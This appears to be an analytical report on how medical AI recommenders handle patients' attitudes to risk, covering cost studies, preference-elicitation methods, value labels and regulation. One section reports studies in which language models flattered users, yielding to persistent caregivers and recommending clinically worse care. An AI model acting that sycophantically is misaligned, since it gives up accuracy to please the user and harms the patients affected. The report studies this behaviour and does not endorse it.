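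The $314 figure covers the 20 general-purpose models, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), and individual models ranged from $209 to $599. Tests accounted for $176 of the AI total and $71 of the physicians'. The physicians had ordered no tests in about two-thirds of the visits, and the models added tests, often routine blood panels, in 45% to 79% of those visits. Systems built specifically for medicine were no more restrained than the general-purpose models.

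Aran and colleagues compare this pattern to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It could also come from caution on the patient's behalf, or from ignoring the burden of testing. Suppose Makins's case included a perfect test with a burden of 0.01 in utility. A risk-neutral patient would want the test when the probability of disease is above 1.7%, and the cautious patient when it is above 0.8%. A system that ignored the burden would recommend it at any probability above zero. A system following any of these three approaches would recommend the test to most patients who might have the disease, so its test orders alone would not show the reason for them.

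Telling the models to save money reduced the cost of their plans, but not to the physicians' level. This suggests that inattention to cost partly explains why the AI plans were more expensive. The models also worked only from written notes, whereas the physicians had seen the patients and may have ruled out problems that the notes left open. Not all the extra orders were wasteful, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had missed.

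The study also shows why self-ratings like those in Basu's experiment need to be checked against an outside standard. A model may rate its plan as conservative and still order more tests than a doctor would. More testing is not always more cautious, since some patients fear a needless biopsy more than a missed diagnosis.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, warns that software that does everything possible for each individual would bankrupt the health system, while software that puts cost-effectiveness first would bring accusations of "AI death panels" (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*). He also says that developers build the chatbots people use at home to keep patients engaged, which is not the same as looking after their health.

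### Giving in to the user

A model that responds too readily to preferences can also do harm. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than Basu used for sycophancy, with 450 cases about older adults, children and animals. Each case has a recommended action, based on clinical guidance, and a worse alternative. The user is usually a caregiver, such as a parent or an adult child, who sometimes asks for the worse alternative and keeps asking for up to five turns.

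Another language model played the caregiver, and a third judged the advice. The table counts only cases in which the tested model gave appropriate advice when first asked a neutral question. It shows the percentage of these cases in which the model gave inappropriate advice at some point in a conversation of up to five turns.

| Model | Neutral follow-up | User wants the worse option | User wants the recommended option |
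|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% | 38.0% |

The models mostly resisted the first request. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of its first replies to users who wanted the worse option, but the total rose to 42% after one more message and 70% by the fifth turn. Chandak and colleagues found that models give the same answer when someone asks the same question in a new conversation, so a model can be very consistent across conversations and still give in to a user during one.

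In one conversation, a caregiver wanted medicine to reduce stomach acid for a baby who was spitting up. Claude Sonnet 5 stated its clinical objections but still offered the unnecessary drug. Models in Basu's experiment had the opposite problem. They acknowledged what the patient wanted but sometimes left their scores unchanged.

The automatic judge probably exaggerates the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. In a matched subset, requests for the worse option raised the failure rate by 20.0 percentage points in one trainee's ratings and 16.7 in the other's, compared with 46.7 in the automatic judge's. The users were also unusually persistent by design, so the percentages do not estimate how often real conversations go wrong. Even so, both trainees found more failures when the user asked for worse care, and the judge rated most of the failures as potentially causing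 moderate or severe harm.

#### Deference and sycophancy

These results do not count against deferring to a patient's attitude to risk, because the worse options in Mishra and colleagues' cases are meant to be clinically worse for the patient. An attitude to risk helps to choose between reasonable options, but the best choice still depends on the odds. In Makins's case, at a 1% probability of disease, going without the drug is worth 0.986 to the cautious patient and taking it is worth 0.9, so going without is better even given her caution. If she asked for the drug anyway, a system that deferred to her attitude would explain this, whereas a sycophantic one would agree to the drug.

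Researchers could therefore tell the two apart by keeping the patient's stated attitude the same and changing the odds. They could also vary how often she repeats her request. A second request may show that she feels strongly, but it adds no information about the disease, so it should seldom change advice that already took her attitude into account.

The form of the preference also matters. Basu's patients described their attitudes, so the model still had to work out which treatment suited them. Mishra's users asked for a particular action, which a model could simply approve. A stated attitude such as "I want to be safe" is information the system needs, whereas a patient who asks for the drug may have misunderstood the risks.

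Clinical guidance does not always settle which option is worse for a particular patient, because someone with an unusual but reasonable attitude to risk could prefer a different one. Mishra and colleagues reduced this problem by checking that the guidance clearly supported one option and by letting the judge accept other established treatments. Software should accept a capable adult's refusal of good care, but it can do so without telling her that refusing is the better choice.

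#### Whose preference the model follows

The models barely distinguished between patients and the people speaking for them. In 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers compared a patient asking for the worse option with an adult child asking for it. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

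The right advice may be the same whether the patient or a caregiver makes the request, but the request is much better evidence of the patient's attitude when she makes it herself. When a caregiver asked for the worse option, the models rarely asked about the patient's preferences or suggested checking them. They did so in 12.6% of the replies that first gave inappropriate advice and in 17.5% of the final replies in conversations where the advice stayed appropriate. A frightened daughter could therefore get advice that suits her own attitude to risk, even though her mother will have to live with the results of the treatment.

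## Ways to represent, show and defer to a patient's attitude

A recommender that follows a patient's attitude to risk has to store that attitude in some form, show her how it affects the advice, and let her change it. Each form suits a different view of whose attitude should count. The table applies four designs to Makins's case, where the side effects of treatment are a loss of 0.1 and the untreated disease is a loss of 0.7.

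| What the software stores | View it serves | Advice at p = 10% | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 14% | Risk neutrality for everyone | Withhold | Cautious patients miss a drug they want |
| A threshold for each patient | The patient's own attitude | Treat if her threshold is below 10% | An error of a few points reverses the advice |
| A range of reasonable attitudes | Professional limits, with the patient choosing inside them | Depends on her attitude | A patient who wants a recommendation gets none |
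| A separate score for each outcome | No weighing inside the software | Treat if the disease is over ten times as bad as the side effects | Scores based on averages leave out her caution |

### From a questionnaire to a treatment

Statistical methods for matching treatments to patients usually maximise one outcome that the researchers choose in advance. Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, combine two outcomes and let a questionnaire determine how much each one counts. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, a lecture by one of the method's inventors and two colleagues, explain that patients could not set the weights themselves without special training. The method works in four steps:

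1. The patient answers yes-or-no questions about treatment. A model assumes that a hidden preference, h, lies behind her answers, and that the log odds of a "yes" rise or fall in a straight line with h.
2. The software finds the h that best fits her answers and converts it into a weight, w, between 0 and 1.
3. Using data from earlier patients, it predicts how well each drug would control her symptoms and how far she would avoid side effects.
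4. It recommends the drug with the higher value of w × symptom control + (1 − w) × freedom from side effects.

Suppose a patient answers nine equally informative questions, and "yes" always favours symptom control. If she says yes to six, symptom control gets a weight of about 0.76. If drug A scores 0.6 for symptom control and 0.5 for freedom from side effects, and drug B scores 0.5 and 0.7, she should take A, by 0.58 to 0.55. One different answer would change the recommendation, because with five yeses the weight would be 0.59 and B would win by 0.58 to 0.56.

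Butler and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, a large American trial of schizophrenia drugs, using nine questions about patients' attitudes to medication. Symptom control favoured the newer drugs, while side effects tended to favour an older one, perphenazine. The rule combining both outcomes fell between the two. They also proved that, if its assumptions hold, the method does as well as one that uses each patient's true preference, given enough patients and enough questions, though nine questions are far too few to reach that ideal.

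The weight w describes how much a patient cares about each outcome, and the method then averages, so it doesn't account for her attitude to risk. Butler and colleagues partly address this by proving that, for a choice between two treatments, some weight will reproduce the choice of anyone who never prefers a treatment that is worse on both outcomes. But the weight that reproduces a cautious patient's choice may misstate how much she cares about each outcome. In Makins's case, the patient thinks the disease is seven times as bad as the side effects and wants the drug once her chance of disease reaches 7.4%. To recommend the drug from that point, the software would have to record the disease as 13.5 times as bad.

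That false record would lead the software to give her the wrong recommendation on her next decision. Suppose another drug with the same side effects only cuts her chance of the disease from 60% to 50%. With the disease recorded as 13.5 times as bad as the side effects, the software recommends the drug. By her cautious function, r(q) = q², taking it is worth 0.375 and refusing it 0.412, so she would refuse. A system used for more than one of her decisions therefore has to store her outcome values and her attitude to risk separately.

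Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, extend the method to more than two drugs and to a series of decisions, with a new questionnaire at each stage. In their example, a student with epilepsy accepts more seizures and gives up driving to keep a clear head for college, then reverses the choice after moving to the suburbs. After the move, a drug chosen from the student's first-year profile would be the wrong one. Zhong and Wang have tested their method only in simulations, and it still ranks treatments by a weighted average.

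### Learning preferences from doctors

Questionnaires take time, so some researchers infer patients' preferences from what their doctors prescribed. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* assumes that doctors try to choose what is best by each patient's own preferences, and sometimes fail. Software can then search for the preferences that make the doctors' decisions look most sensible. In simulations by Kosorok and colleagues with 100 patients whose doctors picked the best treatment 60% of the time, the doctors' choices scored 0.39 on average and the learned treatment rule scored 1.75, out of a possible 1.90.

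But the simulated doctors had no attitude to risk. Suppose every patient in a hospital is cautious and every doctor gives Makins's drug only above 14%. The software would infer that the patients think the disease is seven times as bad as the side effects and don't mind risk. It would then advise withholding the drug at 10% and present the doctors' attitude as the patients' preference. This could happen in practice, because patients often differ from their own doctors over risk.

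*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) relies on clinicians more openly. It describes a measure based on clinicians' judgments of which of two complete results is better, such as fewer symptoms with a side effect or more symptoms without one. The measure is the probability that the result of treatment would be better than the result of no treatment among similar patients. This avoids combining all outcomes into one score, but it ignores how much better one result is than another. In Makins's case, when the probability of disease is 10%, treatment gives the better result one time in ten, whether the disease is disabling or annoying. A developer who recommended whichever option gives the better result more than half the time would withhold the drug until the disease was more likely than not, although even the risk-inclined patient wants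 it once that probability reaches 27%.

### Which preferences lead to which treatment

*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) describes software that doesn't need a patient's preferences as input. It keeps a separate reward for each outcome, calculates the best treatment for every possible weighting of those rewards, and shows the range of weightings for which each treatment is best. Lizotte and colleagues call this inverse preference elicitation. A patient whose preferences fall near the edge of a range can see that two treatments are about equally good for her, and choose between them based on something like the dosing schedule.

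They also analyzed data from the CATIE trial. For patients whose first drug had failed to control their symptoms, clozapine was best unless they cared strongly about avoiding weight gain. For patients starting treatment, olanzapine was best if only symptoms mattered, and ziprasidone if only weight mattered. Perphenazine and quetiapine were never best, whatever the relative importance of symptoms and weight.

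A drug can look pointless if developers leave out the outcome it is good for. A developer might drop perphenazine from the software's list for this reason, even though side effects tended to favour it in Butler's analysis of the same trial. That analysis counted side effects of every kind and grouped the newer drugs together.

*Set-Valued Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Competing Outcomes* (Laber and Lizotte, 2013) recommends a set of treatments instead of a single one when outcomes conflict. This suits the view that professionals should draw up the options and patients should choose among them. But it also gives the doctor's own attitude to risk more influence if the patient asks which treatment to take.

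### Showing where the advice flips

Lizotte's weightings concern outcomes, but the same approach works for risk. Suppose the patient's risk function is r(q) = q^k. In Makins's case, with a 10% probability of disease, the advice changes from waiting to treatment once k rises above about 1.46. The software can therefore report "treat if you are cautious, wait if you are not" without knowing how cautious the patient is.

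That wording is accurate but not very helpful. It asks the patient to classify herself, and she may think that being cautious means avoiding drugs. A better display describes the trade:

> Your chance of having the disabling disease is about 1 in 10. If 10 people like you go without the drug, about 9 stay well and 1 becomes disabled. If all 10 take it, none becomes disabled, but all 10 have the side effects. If you would accept the side effects to remove a 1 in 10 chance of the disease, taking the drug fits your preferences. If you would accept them only to remove a bigger chance, waiting fits them better.

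Most patients don't need this display, because their attitude would not change the advice.

| Probability of disease | Cautious | Risk-neutral | Risk-inclined | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | A recommendation to wait |
| 10% | Treat | Withhold | Withhold | The flip point |
| 20% | Treat | Treat | Withhold | The flip point |
| 40% | Treat | Treat | Treat | A recommendation to treat |

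The table assumes that the harm from side effects is 0.1. At a 10% probability of disease, both the cautious and the risk-neutral patient would take the drug if that harm were less than 0.07, and both would refuse it if the harm were more than about 0.13. The software should therefore ask the patient how bad the side effects would be for her before it asks about risk, since her first answer may make the second question unnecessary.

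### A label for the software's values

A flip point helps a patient with one decision, but a hospital choosing between products needs to know what each one tends to recommend. Goldberg and colleagues proposed a "Values In the Model" label for this purpose in *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (*NEJM AI*, 2026). *The Value Sensitivity Gap* compares it to a nutrition label. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* mentions cost saving, patient autonomy and aggressive treatment as priorities the label might reveal.

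Goldberg and colleagues illustrate the need with a 60-year-old man who has lower back pain. Software tuned for a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends a scan, while software tuned for an insurer recommends physical therapy and waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation. The label would separate these values about money and resources from those that concern the individual patient, including risk tolerance.

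Developers would state on the label whether they built the system to take a particular side. The rest of the label would come from tests on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers, ethicists and others would answer the same cases, so the label could show that a system agrees with most insurers but not most patients. In one trial case, a young woman with anorexia and heart complications refused food supplements, and clinicians split 53% to 47% on whether preventing harm or respecting her refusal mattered more. Fourteen language models also disagreed with one another. The testers would have to replace the cases regularly, because developers may train new models on published ones.

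No such library exists yet at the scale the proposal needs. Chandak and colleagues have made a start by releasing 50 dilemmas, but they regard their results as specific to each version of a model, so every update would need a new label. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international effort to record what people decide in many clinical situations and what they think they ought to decide. Basu's scores suggest that one figure per model would not be enough, since GPT-5.2 rated its advice as more aggressive for the heart patient than for the cancer patient.

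It is also unclear who should run the scheme. The group that proposed the label concluded that no existing organisation has the necessary mix of expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The proposal grew out of a 2025 conference that, according to the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, had support from companies including Microsoft, AWS and Palantir. Firms that sell AI to hospitals have an interest in how such a label turns out, so an independent body should do the testing.

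A label entry such as "conservative" would not show which harms a system avoids, so the label should also give switch points, the chances of disease at which the recommendation changes. For example, the label could list 9% as the point where the system starts recommending treatment in a standard case, where the disease is seven times as bad as the side effects. A hospital could compare that with the risk-neutral threshold of 14% and ask the developer to explain the difference.

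### Asking a language model to try harder

An easier approach is to tell a language model to give the patient's values more weight. Basu tested six ways of doing this on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. Eight of the patient's possible statements should have moved the aggressiveness score in a predictable direction.

| Change to the prompt | Moved as expected | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
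| None | 4 of 8 | 0.67 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 4 of 8 | 0.58 |
| Score each option against several criteria | 5 of 8 | 0.92 |
| Explain what would change if she held the opposite values | 4 of 8 | 0.92 |
| Show examples of how values should change advice | 4 of 8 | 0.92 |
| Send the answer to a second "ethics auditor" | 4 of 8 | 0.67 |
| Report the model's own default leanings first | 5 of 8 | 0.92 |

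Two of the six changes raised agreement with the patient's stated preferences from 0.5 to 0.625, which is one more statement out of eight, in one case, on one run. None of the six changed the scores by a statistically significant amount. The auditor could not have helped, because the experiment recorded its comments without sending them back to the model. The case may also have left too little room for improvement, because GPT-5.2 started at 4 on a scale that ends at 5 and half of the eight statements called for a higher score.

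Listing the patient's values did not help. The model already acknowledged them every time, so the problem was turning them into a recommendation. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* suggests that developers may need to change how they train models. They could also have an ordinary program make the recommendation by comparing the probability of disease with the patient's threshold, while the model asks about her preferences and explains the result. A doctor could then check the calculation, though the model might still misreport what the patient told it.

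### When to ask, and what to do with the answer

Questions about risk are tiring and the answers are noisy, so the software should ask only when the answer could change the advice. That is when the patient's probability of disease lies between about 6%, the lowest threshold at Buchak's limit on reasonable caution, and 27%, the risk-inclined patient's threshold. If patients' probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 50%, about four in ten would fall in this range. The software could give the rest a recommendation without asking about risk.

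For the patient with a 10% chance of the disease, the software can ask about this specific decision twice, first describing a one in ten chance of the disease and later a nine in ten chance that her condition is harmless. If her answers conflict, her doctor should talk to her before anyone records a preference. If they agree, the software can save the answer with its date and the decision it concerned, so that other clinics don't mistake it for her general attitude to risk.

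The software can check whether a patient endorses her attitude to risk by showing her what her choice leads to. If she wants the drug, it can show her that nine in ten people who take it have side effects without benefiting, and ask if she is content with that. If she wants to wait, it can show her that one in ten people who wait become disabled. If she hesitates, she may be rejecting her usual attitude, or she may only be finding the decision hard. A doctor is better placed than a program to find out which.

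#### Silence

A patient who skips the question about her risk attitude hasn't agreed to let the software assume one. If she is awake, the software should show her doctor the flip point, where the recommendation changes, and leave the options unranked. If she is unconscious and the decision can't wait, the software needs a default risk attitude, and at 10% Buchak's cautious default and a risk-neutral one lead to different recommendations.

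In this case the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. A risk-neutral patient who gets the drug loses 0.03 by her own standard (0.93 − 0.90), and a cautious patient who doesn't get it loses 0.033 (0.90 − 0.867). When neither mistake is much worse than the other, a hospital could ask a sample of its patients about this exact trade and make the majority's answer the default. The screen should label it as a default so that nobody later mistakes it for the patient's own view.

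#### One-off changes

The cautious patient could override her usual attitude for one decision by selecting "wait", seeing that waiting means accepting a one in ten chance of the disease, and confirming. Her usual attitude would apply again to her next decision.

The software should keep the patient's attitude to risk separate from the medical evidence, so that repeated requests for a drug don't change the estimated odds. The record should also show who supplied the preference. If a relative did, the screen should prompt the doctor to check with the patient.

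#### When a doctor should challenge the patient

Suppose a patient wants the drug even though her probability of disease is only 1%. If she values the outcomes as before, her risk function would need a k above 15, which would give an even chance of good health almost no weight. At Buchak's limit on reasonable caution, an even chance still counts as 17%. She has more likely misread the odds or expects to barely notice the side effects. A risk-neutral patient would want the drug at 1% if the side effects reduced the value of her outcome by less than 0.007.

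The doctor should ask the patient what she thinks her chances are and what she expects the drug to be like. The software can prompt this conversation whenever her choice implies an attitude to risk outside the reasonable range. The doctor may also want to ask about a sudden change of mind, or an answer she gave with a forceful relative in the room. After this conversation, the doctor need not prescribe a drug that no reasonable attitude to risk would justify.

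Patients also need to be able to challenge the software. Olenski (2026), in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, argues that a patient should know when AI is influencing an important decision, be able to correct its errors about her, and be able to reach a person with the authority to reconsider. Such an appeal would help the cautious patient only if she could see the threshold. Otherwise she might confirm that every fact in her record was right and still not know why the software advised her to wait.

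### What the rules require

The main American and European rules for medical software do not explicitly require developers to disclose the attitude to risk in their software's recommendations. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance put software that gives a single specific recommendation outside the exemption. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this restriction for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate.

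That guidance gives developers some reason to show more than one option in cases like Makins's, where both treating and waiting are reasonable at 10%. A decision threshold is arguably part of the basis for a recommendation, but the guidance doesn't address whose attitude to risk the threshold reflects. The exemption also doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

A separate American rule, HTI-1, created transparency requirements for predictive algorithms in certified health-record software, covering matters such as an algorithm's purpose, training data and performance. As Olenski notes, the rule does not apply to every algorithm or to consumer tools in general, so a patient who asks a chatbot at home may get no benefit from it. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these AI documentation requirements.

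The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require developers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to explain a system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and help users interpret its output. A developer could meet those requirements by documenting how accurately the software estimates a 10% probability of disease, without explaining why it recommends treatment at 14% and not at 7%.
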